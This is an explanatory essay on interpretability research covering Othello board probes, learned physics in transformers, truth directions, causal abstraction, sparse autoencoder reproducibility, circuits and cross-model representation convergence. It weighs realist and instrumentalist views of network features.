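| Li and colleagues, positions that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
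| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The two lists of moves have the same length, so each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move and once as a missing legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means about six wrong moves in 100 positions. The strongest evidence comes from positions that cannot occur in a game, because the network can't have memorised their legal moves.

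However, the network does not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which the probes got every square right with the first layer in which the network's own predictions matched the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions sometimes matched in an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. A simpler rule may be enough late in a game, when most squares are full and most empty ones are legal. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves at that stage, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

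*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the investigation to several other language models, using new probing methods. If probes find the board in networks of many designs, its presence is less likely to be a quirk of one design. But showing that each network uses the board would require intervening on that network.

### Planets without a law of force

Interventions of this kind test what a network does on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network would rely on the same variables when it learned a new task. Their main example was planetary motion. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses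 of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested its *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of rule a learner tends to adopt when many rules fit a small amount of data.

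1. The researchers specify the state that the network should have learned to use. Here it consists of the relative positions and velocities of the bodies and their masses.
2. They create 100 small datasets. Each has 100 points from different orbits, labelled with the value of some linear function of the state. The function differs from one dataset to the next.
3. They *fine-tune* a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task.
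4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits. For each pair of inputs, the researchers calculate how similarly the copies treat them.
5. They repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

The similarity of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over datasets D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²,

where m_D(x) is the prediction for x from the copy trained on dataset D. If the network relies on the state, two orbits that get similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the copies. They often did not. The copies gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

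In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Given the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

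The five formulas show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contained five other laws. A program that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions are noisy, and that formula can easily change from sample to sample.

The comparison with the oracle also puts the network at a disadvantage, because the network has to infer the state from a list of positions. A planet's mass is almost impossible to infer this way, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, and the simulation left out the forces between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection with an experiment that used pairs of bodies of similar mass and supplied two correct outputs for each orbit, and the network still did badly.

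A more serious objection is that the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions made distances hard to learn. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The tokens started with random vectors, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the trained network had only partly learned this. The best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The network can hardly calculate a force from distances it represents this inaccurately.

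Liu and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates instead, with some random noise added to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions each network received. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun, as a vector, and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next. In a network that received only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. In a network that received 100, the figure was about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network that received more positions also predicted better.

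These results show that the failure in the original study was not inevitable for transformers. But Liu and colleagues looked for these variables only with linear probes. They did not change the force variable to see whether the predicted path would bend, or fine-tune the networks on a new task as Vafa and colleagues had done. An instrumentalist would point out that which variable a network contained depended on its design, as instrumentalism predicts. A realist can reply that planets are subject to a force and also move in ellipses, so each network may have found a different fact about the same orbit.

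Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, so a network that relied on the board should give the same prediction for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Networks trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

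This grouping fits an instrumentalist view, since it reflects what the network had to predict. But it doesn't contradict the interventions, which tested how the network predicts moves, not how it learns something new. Training on Othello helped with some new tasks that depend on the board. After fine-tuning to judge whether a board had more black discs or more white ones, the transformer pre-trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pre-training. Pre-training evidently gave the network some useful information about the board, despite its poor score with random labels.

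Vafa and colleagues cite other research suggesting that an Othello network works by a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules that each cover a limited set of cases. Such rules could still compute the owner of each disc, and later layers could use the result. Disc ownership would then be a real variable in the network, even though the network had no general rule for updating the board.

### True sentences and the standards for belief

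Researchers can compare probes of an Othello model with an exact record of the board. Checking whether a language model has a variable for truth is harder, because many other properties correlate with truth in ordinary sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and looked for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5.

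Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on simple statements did badly on their negations. For example, a probe might learn to detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and so classify "Paris is not in France" as true along with "Paris is in France".

They also argue that the method that uses no labels has a conceptual problem, because many properties besides truth belong to a statement or its negation but not both. For instance, if most people accept a statement, they usually reject its negation, so a direction for popular opinion could satisfy the method's requirements as well as a direction for truth.

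In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal variable a belief.

- *Accuracy*: the variable should generally be right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements should fit together. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1.
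- *Uniformity*: the same variable should work across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the variable in producing its output.

A probe can be shown to be accurate on the statements used to test it. Testing for coherence and uniformity requires negations, combinations of statements and new subjects. Showing that the model uses the variable requires an intervention, and this criterion corresponds to causal deployment in the survey by Shi and colleagues. The four criteria are stricter than those for credences read from a model's outputs, because a model could give coherent answers without any single variable meeting all four.

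Later research found truth directions that meet more of these criteria, at least for short factual statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on one set of statements worked on others. By adding or subtracting a direction, they could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the model uses that direction. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes can fail on negated statements. They found one direction that separates true statements from false ones in general, and another whose relation to truth reverses when the statement is negated. A probe must be trained on both affirmative and negated statements to distinguish the two.

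The evidence for uniformity across kinds of task is weaker. Azizian and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear classifiers to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer well. This doesn't directly contradict the results for factual statements, because a model may process the truth of sentences it reads differently from the correctness of its own answers. But a lie detector would have to work on the model's own answers, so transfer between lists of facts is not enough to show that it would be reliable.

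### When the map does the work

*Causal abstraction* gives a general method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher supplies a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. She runs the network on two inputs and uses the map to replace the value of one variable in the first run with its value from the second. She then compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same replacement. If the two agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm correctly describes the network at a higher level.

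Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Almost any algorithm can then be matched to any network, under certain assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. They also applied the test to language models with random weights, using a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. These models can't do the task, but with sufficiently powerful maps they passed the test 100% of the time.

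For example, suppose the coin network has received eight flips, with three heads among the odd-numbered flips and three among the even-numbered ones. A researcher claims that the network counts the heads in the two groups separately and adds the counts at the end. She replaces the odd count with the one from another sequence, which is 1. Under her algorithm, the total is now 1 + 3 = 4 heads in eight flips, and the forecast probability of heads is (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.5.

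With an unrestricted map, she can find a real sequence with one head among the odd flips and three among the even ones, and insert the activations the network had for it. The network then also forecasts 0.5, so her claim passes. But the claim that the network counts the first four flips separately from the last four would pass in the same way, because the map does the counting and the network only receives the finished state of another sequence.

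One reply is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions. If the network uses a single direction for the total number of heads, a linear map can transfer only the other sequence's whole total. The forecast will then usually be wrong, so the claim about odd and even flips will fail. The intervention by Nanda and colleagues passes under this restriction because it only adds a vector.

However, a linear restriction may be too strict. It would exclude a method of reading the two properties stored as f₁ − f₂ that an ordinary network layer could carry out. Whether a variable meets the restriction also depends on how researchers define it, as with the colours of the discs in Othello. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is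 the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

A more principled restriction would allow only operations that later layers of the network could perform. Shi and colleagues describe a similar argument from research on sparse autoencoders, which holds that a representation may be of no use to the network if decoding it takes a long search. They note that the researchers who made this argument did not test it.

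Another reply is to require that the map generalise to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that asking whether a system implements a computation is most useful when the question is tied to generalisation and prediction. A map that only lists the activations for every sequence of eight flips would have no entry for a sequence of nine. This requirement may not be enough, because a powerful map could itself learn the algorithm and apply it to new inputs. A researcher can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it works there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what that network learned.

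### Real in the network

The Othello board does well by these standards. A simple change to the activations alters the predicted moves in the right way, and Li and colleagues' method also works on boards that no game can produce. The board variable is therefore real in the sense that the network uses it to predict moves, though this conclusion is limited to the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models that refuse harmful requests. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, those activations are a cause of refusal under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also produce it, and the change may not work on new prompts designed to get around refusals.

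An intervention also can't show that the variable stands for something outside the network. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to match an impossible board, the network predicted moves for that board. Its later layers responded to the variable the same way whether or not it was correct. We know the variable normally corresponds to a real board only because we know the rules that produced the training games.

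A network trained on draws from Pólya's urn, which has no fixed bias, could pass the same intervention test as one trained on bent coins. To tell the two sources apart, a researcher would have to intervene on the urn or the coin, not on the network.

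## Whether features found in large models are discovered or constructed

Researchers who study an Othello network know in advance that the board matters, so they can train a probe to look for it. Nobody has a complete list of what matters in a large language model, so researchers use methods that generate a list of internal variables from the activations alone. The items on that list might be parts of the network that the method discovered, or they might be products of the method. One way to investigate is to change something that should make no difference, such as the method's random starting point, and check whether the list stays the same. Another is to compare different networks.

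### How a sparse autoencoder produces its list

The most common of these methods is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Let h be the vector of activations at one layer when a language model processes a particular token. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The vector z has one entry for each feature on the list, usually many more entries than h. The function σ sets most of them to zero and allows none to be negative. Each column of the matrix W₂ is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction ĥ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

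‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty on the entries of z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and α sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers label an entry of z only after training, when they collect the texts on which it is large and write a label such as "Arabic script".

The researcher must choose the layer, the training text, the length of the list and the function σ. In the original design, the penalty is the sum of the entries of z. In the newer *TopK* design, σ keeps only the k largest entries, and the researcher chooses k. These choices affect which features appear, but none of them comes from the network under study.

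Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, describe it fully, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Suppose the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and training penalises the sum of the activations. With six features, reconstructing a blue square takes two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. With nine, it takes a single activation of √2, or about 1.41, along a direction halfway between "blue" and "square". Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the nine features for their lower penalty, although the network has only six variables. In the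 extreme case, an autoencoder with as many features as training examples could reconstruct each example perfectly by giving it its own feature, which would explain nothing about the network.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Whether "blue square" is a feature of this network depends on the definition. Under the most demanding definition, a feature is a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out. In practice, researchers often mean a property of the input that the network represents, where manipulating the representation changes the output in a sensible way. Theorists often just assume a set of features and study how a network could store them. The "blue square" direction fails the most demanding definition but might well meet the practical one, since adding it could make a model describe a blue square.

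The *strong feature hypothesis* is that a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and each standing for one property a person can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote researchers who hoped to list every feature in a model and so confirm, for example, that it will never lie. A weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions, has much better support. For example, the Othello network has directions for disc ownership.

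There are three reasons to doubt the strong version. Properties don't come in obvious units, since "dog" could be one property or a grouping of breeds. A variable can also matter to a computation without standing for anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the program's inputs would struggle to label it. And a system can do something reliably without any variable for it. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched millions of continuations, and no single part of the program contains the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. None of this shows that a particular feature is unreal, but it suggests that even a perfect list of features could omit much of what a network does.

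Leask and colleagues call a list of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic* (its features don't break down into simpler ones). These properties can be tested separately.

### Lists from different random seeds

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which a computer generates from a value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, so only the seed differed.

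The order of the features on a list is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature on one list with exactly one on the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for reconstructing them. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so they would rarely meet this threshold.

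By this standard, the two lists shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while longer lists and more active features per token reduced it. Many features without a close match still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the feature it was paired with on the other list was almost unrelated.

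A defender of the view that features are discovered can reply that the true list of features is very long and each autoencoder finds a different part of it. If so, features found by only one autoencoder should eventually disappear as researchers train more. With nine autoencoders, the share of such features fell to about 35%, and the trend fitted a curve that levels off above zero, though nine are too few to determine where.

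In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the design of the autoencoder.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
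|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (sum penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one list for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The original design gives the most reproducible lists of features but the least accurate reconstructions. With more training, the unstable features in the main TopK design levelled off at about 8% of the list.

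Stable features, which recur across seeds, also had more influence on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the reconstruction, put the result back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

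Gerasimov and colleagues also propose an explanation for the unstable features. If several features lie in the same plane, different pairs of directions can describe that plane equally well, just as two different pairs of factors could fit the same ability tests. To test this, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since the researchers had put all 100 features into the data, a feature's failure to reappear doesn't prove that the data contain no true features.

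In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs lay in roughly the same region of activation space, as this explanation predicts. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, that region covered about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Agreement on such a large region is fairly weak evidence of specific shared structure. The researchers also don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

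They then combined features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. Other researchers have made feature lists more consistent by tying features to typical data points, by giving the features a fixed order, or by training on text that the model itself generated. These methods are useful, but a method can be consistent simply because it has less freedom. A rule that always divided activation space along the same arbitrary lines would produce the same features from every random seed. Reproducible features are better evidence of real variables if the network also depends on them, as GPT-2 did on the stable ones.

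### Features that split and merge

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, varying the number of features from 768 to 98,304. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had already shown that a feature can split into several when the autoencoder has more features. In that earlier work, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three features, including one for letters and one for digits.

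To test whether longer lists only make finer distinctions, Leask and colleagues moved features from a longer list into a shorter one. If a transferred feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the shorter list lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated information already there. Features with no close match on the shorter list tended to help, so short lists leave out some information as well as making coarser distinctions. The list of 1,536 features had 657 with no close match on the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

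They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to test whether those features were sums of simpler ones. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler components, about four for each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

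This is evidence that features on long lists are often not atomic. However, the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. A feature can also be a sum of simpler directions and still work as a unit. If later layers use the whole Einstein direction to retrieve his date of birth, "Einstein" is a variable in that computation, even though its direction is close to those for other scientists. Testing whether a feature works as a unit requires intervening on the network, not just comparing directions.

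Leask and colleagues conclude that no single length is correct for a list of features and that researchers should choose one to suit their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and think finding them would require other methods.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

If a method finds convincing features in a network that has learned nothing, a convincing feature is not evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they used a model that received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so it had no consistent information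 about the text.

Language models scored the features. One read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

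A random network can produce features like these because it still carries information about which token it received. A feature in such a network that responds only to the word "dog" is easy to explain and represents a real property of the input, but training did not create it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, the features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In random networks, they mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

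These results are stronger evidence against the automatic scores than against sparse autoencoders. Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although explanations of the remaining features could still score well. Heap and colleagues also cite research on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

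The autoencoder's own training raises a similar problem. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which the autoencoder's directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score may therefore be weak evidence that an autoencoder's directions are the right ones.

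### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's neurons and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one circuit, and only one account of how it works, meets the usual standards. They used networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

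One program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that the two are not both true. Another could check whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The two programs always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables, so a researcher might expect the network to use only one of the programs.

Méloux and colleagues first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself. Many did so without error, and the neurons in a given part could be consistently interpreted as carrying out more than one set of logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and used the causal abstraction test to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

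XOR has only four possible inputs, so each neuron has at most four different activations, and researchers can easily find several interpretations that fit them. A task with more inputs would probably rule out many of these interpretations. But nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so a researcher who finds one that works can't easily tell whether others work equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network does have a unique ideal explanation, given in terms of the structures it has learned. By their definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out accounts that match only the output, and is stricter than the test with XOR, which allowed researchers to reduce each neuron's activation to true or false. However, the only explanation that matches every activation exactly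 is a copy of the network, which wouldn't help anyone understand it. Any useful explanation has to leave something out, and the definition doesn't specify what. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn.

### Agreement between models

Comparisons between networks provide another kind of evidence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models are converging on similar representations, and report that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between pieces of data in more similar ways. They hypothesise that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. On this view, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images, text and brain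 activity are projections of one underlying reality.

Activations from two models can't be compared directly, because their vectors may have different lengths and their entries don't correspond, so researchers compare the distances between inputs within each model. Suppose they have 1,000 photographs with captions. They give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision model places nearest, then do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many of the ten match. If the models were unrelated, about 1% would match by chance. Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the two models' full tables of similarities between inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1.

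If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models have more chances of a high alignment score. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, note that both depth and width can distort the measurements, so researchers need suitable baselines. Other work had questioned whether the trend held for newer language models, but Herbst and colleagues found that it does, provided that the captions are clean and informative enough. Agreement between separately trained vision and language models could exceed agreement within models trained to align images with text, but it was well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models.

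*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports convergence between vision and language models, and reports that what they share reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical, based on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Training made these models less alike, lowering their average CKA score with each other from 0.864 to 0.612. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality.

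The comparison with untrained models shows that a high similarity score between two language models can arise without learning, but not that the similarity between trained models has the same source. Two random networks may agree because both preserve the similarities between their input tokens, and training could replace this with weaker agreement based on meaning. This explanation is also less convincing when a vision model is compared with a language model, because one takes pixels as input and the other takes words. A random vision network would mostly preserve similarities of colour and a random language network similarities of wording, and there is little reason to expect these to match. Measuring the agreement between untrained vision and language models would test this.

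Models that organise their inputs similarly might still use the information differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions in each model's activations that most increase its tendency to produce a given word, or to assign an image to a given class. These directions mostly agree between vision and language models after a rotation, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. The researchers also rotated a word's direction from a text-only language model and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that processes both images and text. This changed which object the model reported in that region, but not what it reported elsewhere in the image.

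This result is more than a correlation, because the transferred direction changes the output as expected. However, some of the agreement may come from human language, because a model that describes images in words has learned from text as well as pictures, and people chose the image classifiers' class names.

### A shared world or a shared record of it

Two networks can agree because they have found the same fact, because they learned from the same distorted record, or because their design leads them to the same answer. In the coin example, the faulty camera records heads 74% of the time for a coin with a bias of 0.8. Networks trained on its records will all wrongly estimate the bias as 0.74, however many there are.

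Adding a second camera with different faults would help, because the two would then be unlikely to agree on 0.74. Comparing vision and language models provides a similar check, since photographs and sentences distort the world in different ways. But people choose what to photograph and write about according to their interests, so both records contain many more weddings than empty fields. Agreement between the models is therefore good evidence that they have learned something more general than the details of pixels or words, but weaker evidence that what they have learned is independent of human interests. A stronger test would use data that people hadn't selected, such as automatic recordings from different kinds of sensor.

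Even perfect agreement about distances wouldn't show that any list of features is correct, because a rotation preserves distances but can mix the features. Huh and colleagues' evidence therefore supports claims about the overall arrangement of the data more than claims about individual features such as "Einstein" or "make sure".

### Realists, instrumentalists and structural realists

Realists about features think that networks contain them before anyone looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this view on the grounds that the world has regularities, training data inherit them, and a network can succeed on new data only to the extent that it has learned or approximated them. A good explanation should therefore reveal structure that is already there. A realist can treat the unstable lists of features as failures of sparse autoencoders. Realism predicts the stable features in GPT-2 and the convergence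 of vision and language models. It would be hard to defend if untrained vision and language models agreed as much as trained ones, or if better methods continued to produce different but equally successful lists.

Paulo and Belrose favour a more instrumentalist interpretation. They describe an autoencoder's list as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. If two lists reconstruct the activations equally well, the activations are no reason to believe one over the other, but a researcher can still use whichever is more convenient. This interpretation fits the effects of seed and list length. There may still be something to discover, as the artificial features in a plane show. A set of features would be evidence against this position if several unrelated methods found it independently and it predicted the effects of new interventions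 better than any rival set. An instrumentalist could still use such features without believing in them, but could no longer give non-uniqueness as the reason.

Structural realists can point to the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found and to the rotations between models, where relations agree even if individual features don't. But Culcu reports that structural realism is absent from the machine-learning literature. That review covered only five papers, chosen partly because they were accessible to a single researcher, and one person classified them. Three treated structure as something people impose, and none treated it as something that exists independently in nature. The sample is too small to establish what the field believes, and it omits the paper by Huh and colleagues, whose hypothesis about shared distances comes close to structural realism. Structural realism would lose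 support if the shared relations disappeared under better baselines, or if matching two trained networks required translations so flexible that they could also match a trained network to a random one.

### Judging features by what they explain

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network, and they draw a comparison to biology to support this. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, because each level answers different questions. In the same way, a short list of features might be best for predicting what a model will do in general, and a long one for finding out why it made a particular mistake. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Baker and colleagues similarly don't regard stricter uses of the word "representation"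 as more correct than looser ones, because different uses suit different research projects.

This approach easily accommodates features that split, since a feature for dogs and a feature for greyhounds don't contradict each other. The XOR network is harder to accommodate because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the method of simplification constant, so the rival circuits can't be answers to different questions. A pluralist could accept both circuits as useful for prediction, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, or require further evidence before accepting either as an account of how the network works.

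Pluralism would be unnecessary if one division proved best for every purpose. It would also be of little help if two divisions predicted different results for the same intervention, because researchers could carry out the intervention and reject at least one of the divisions.
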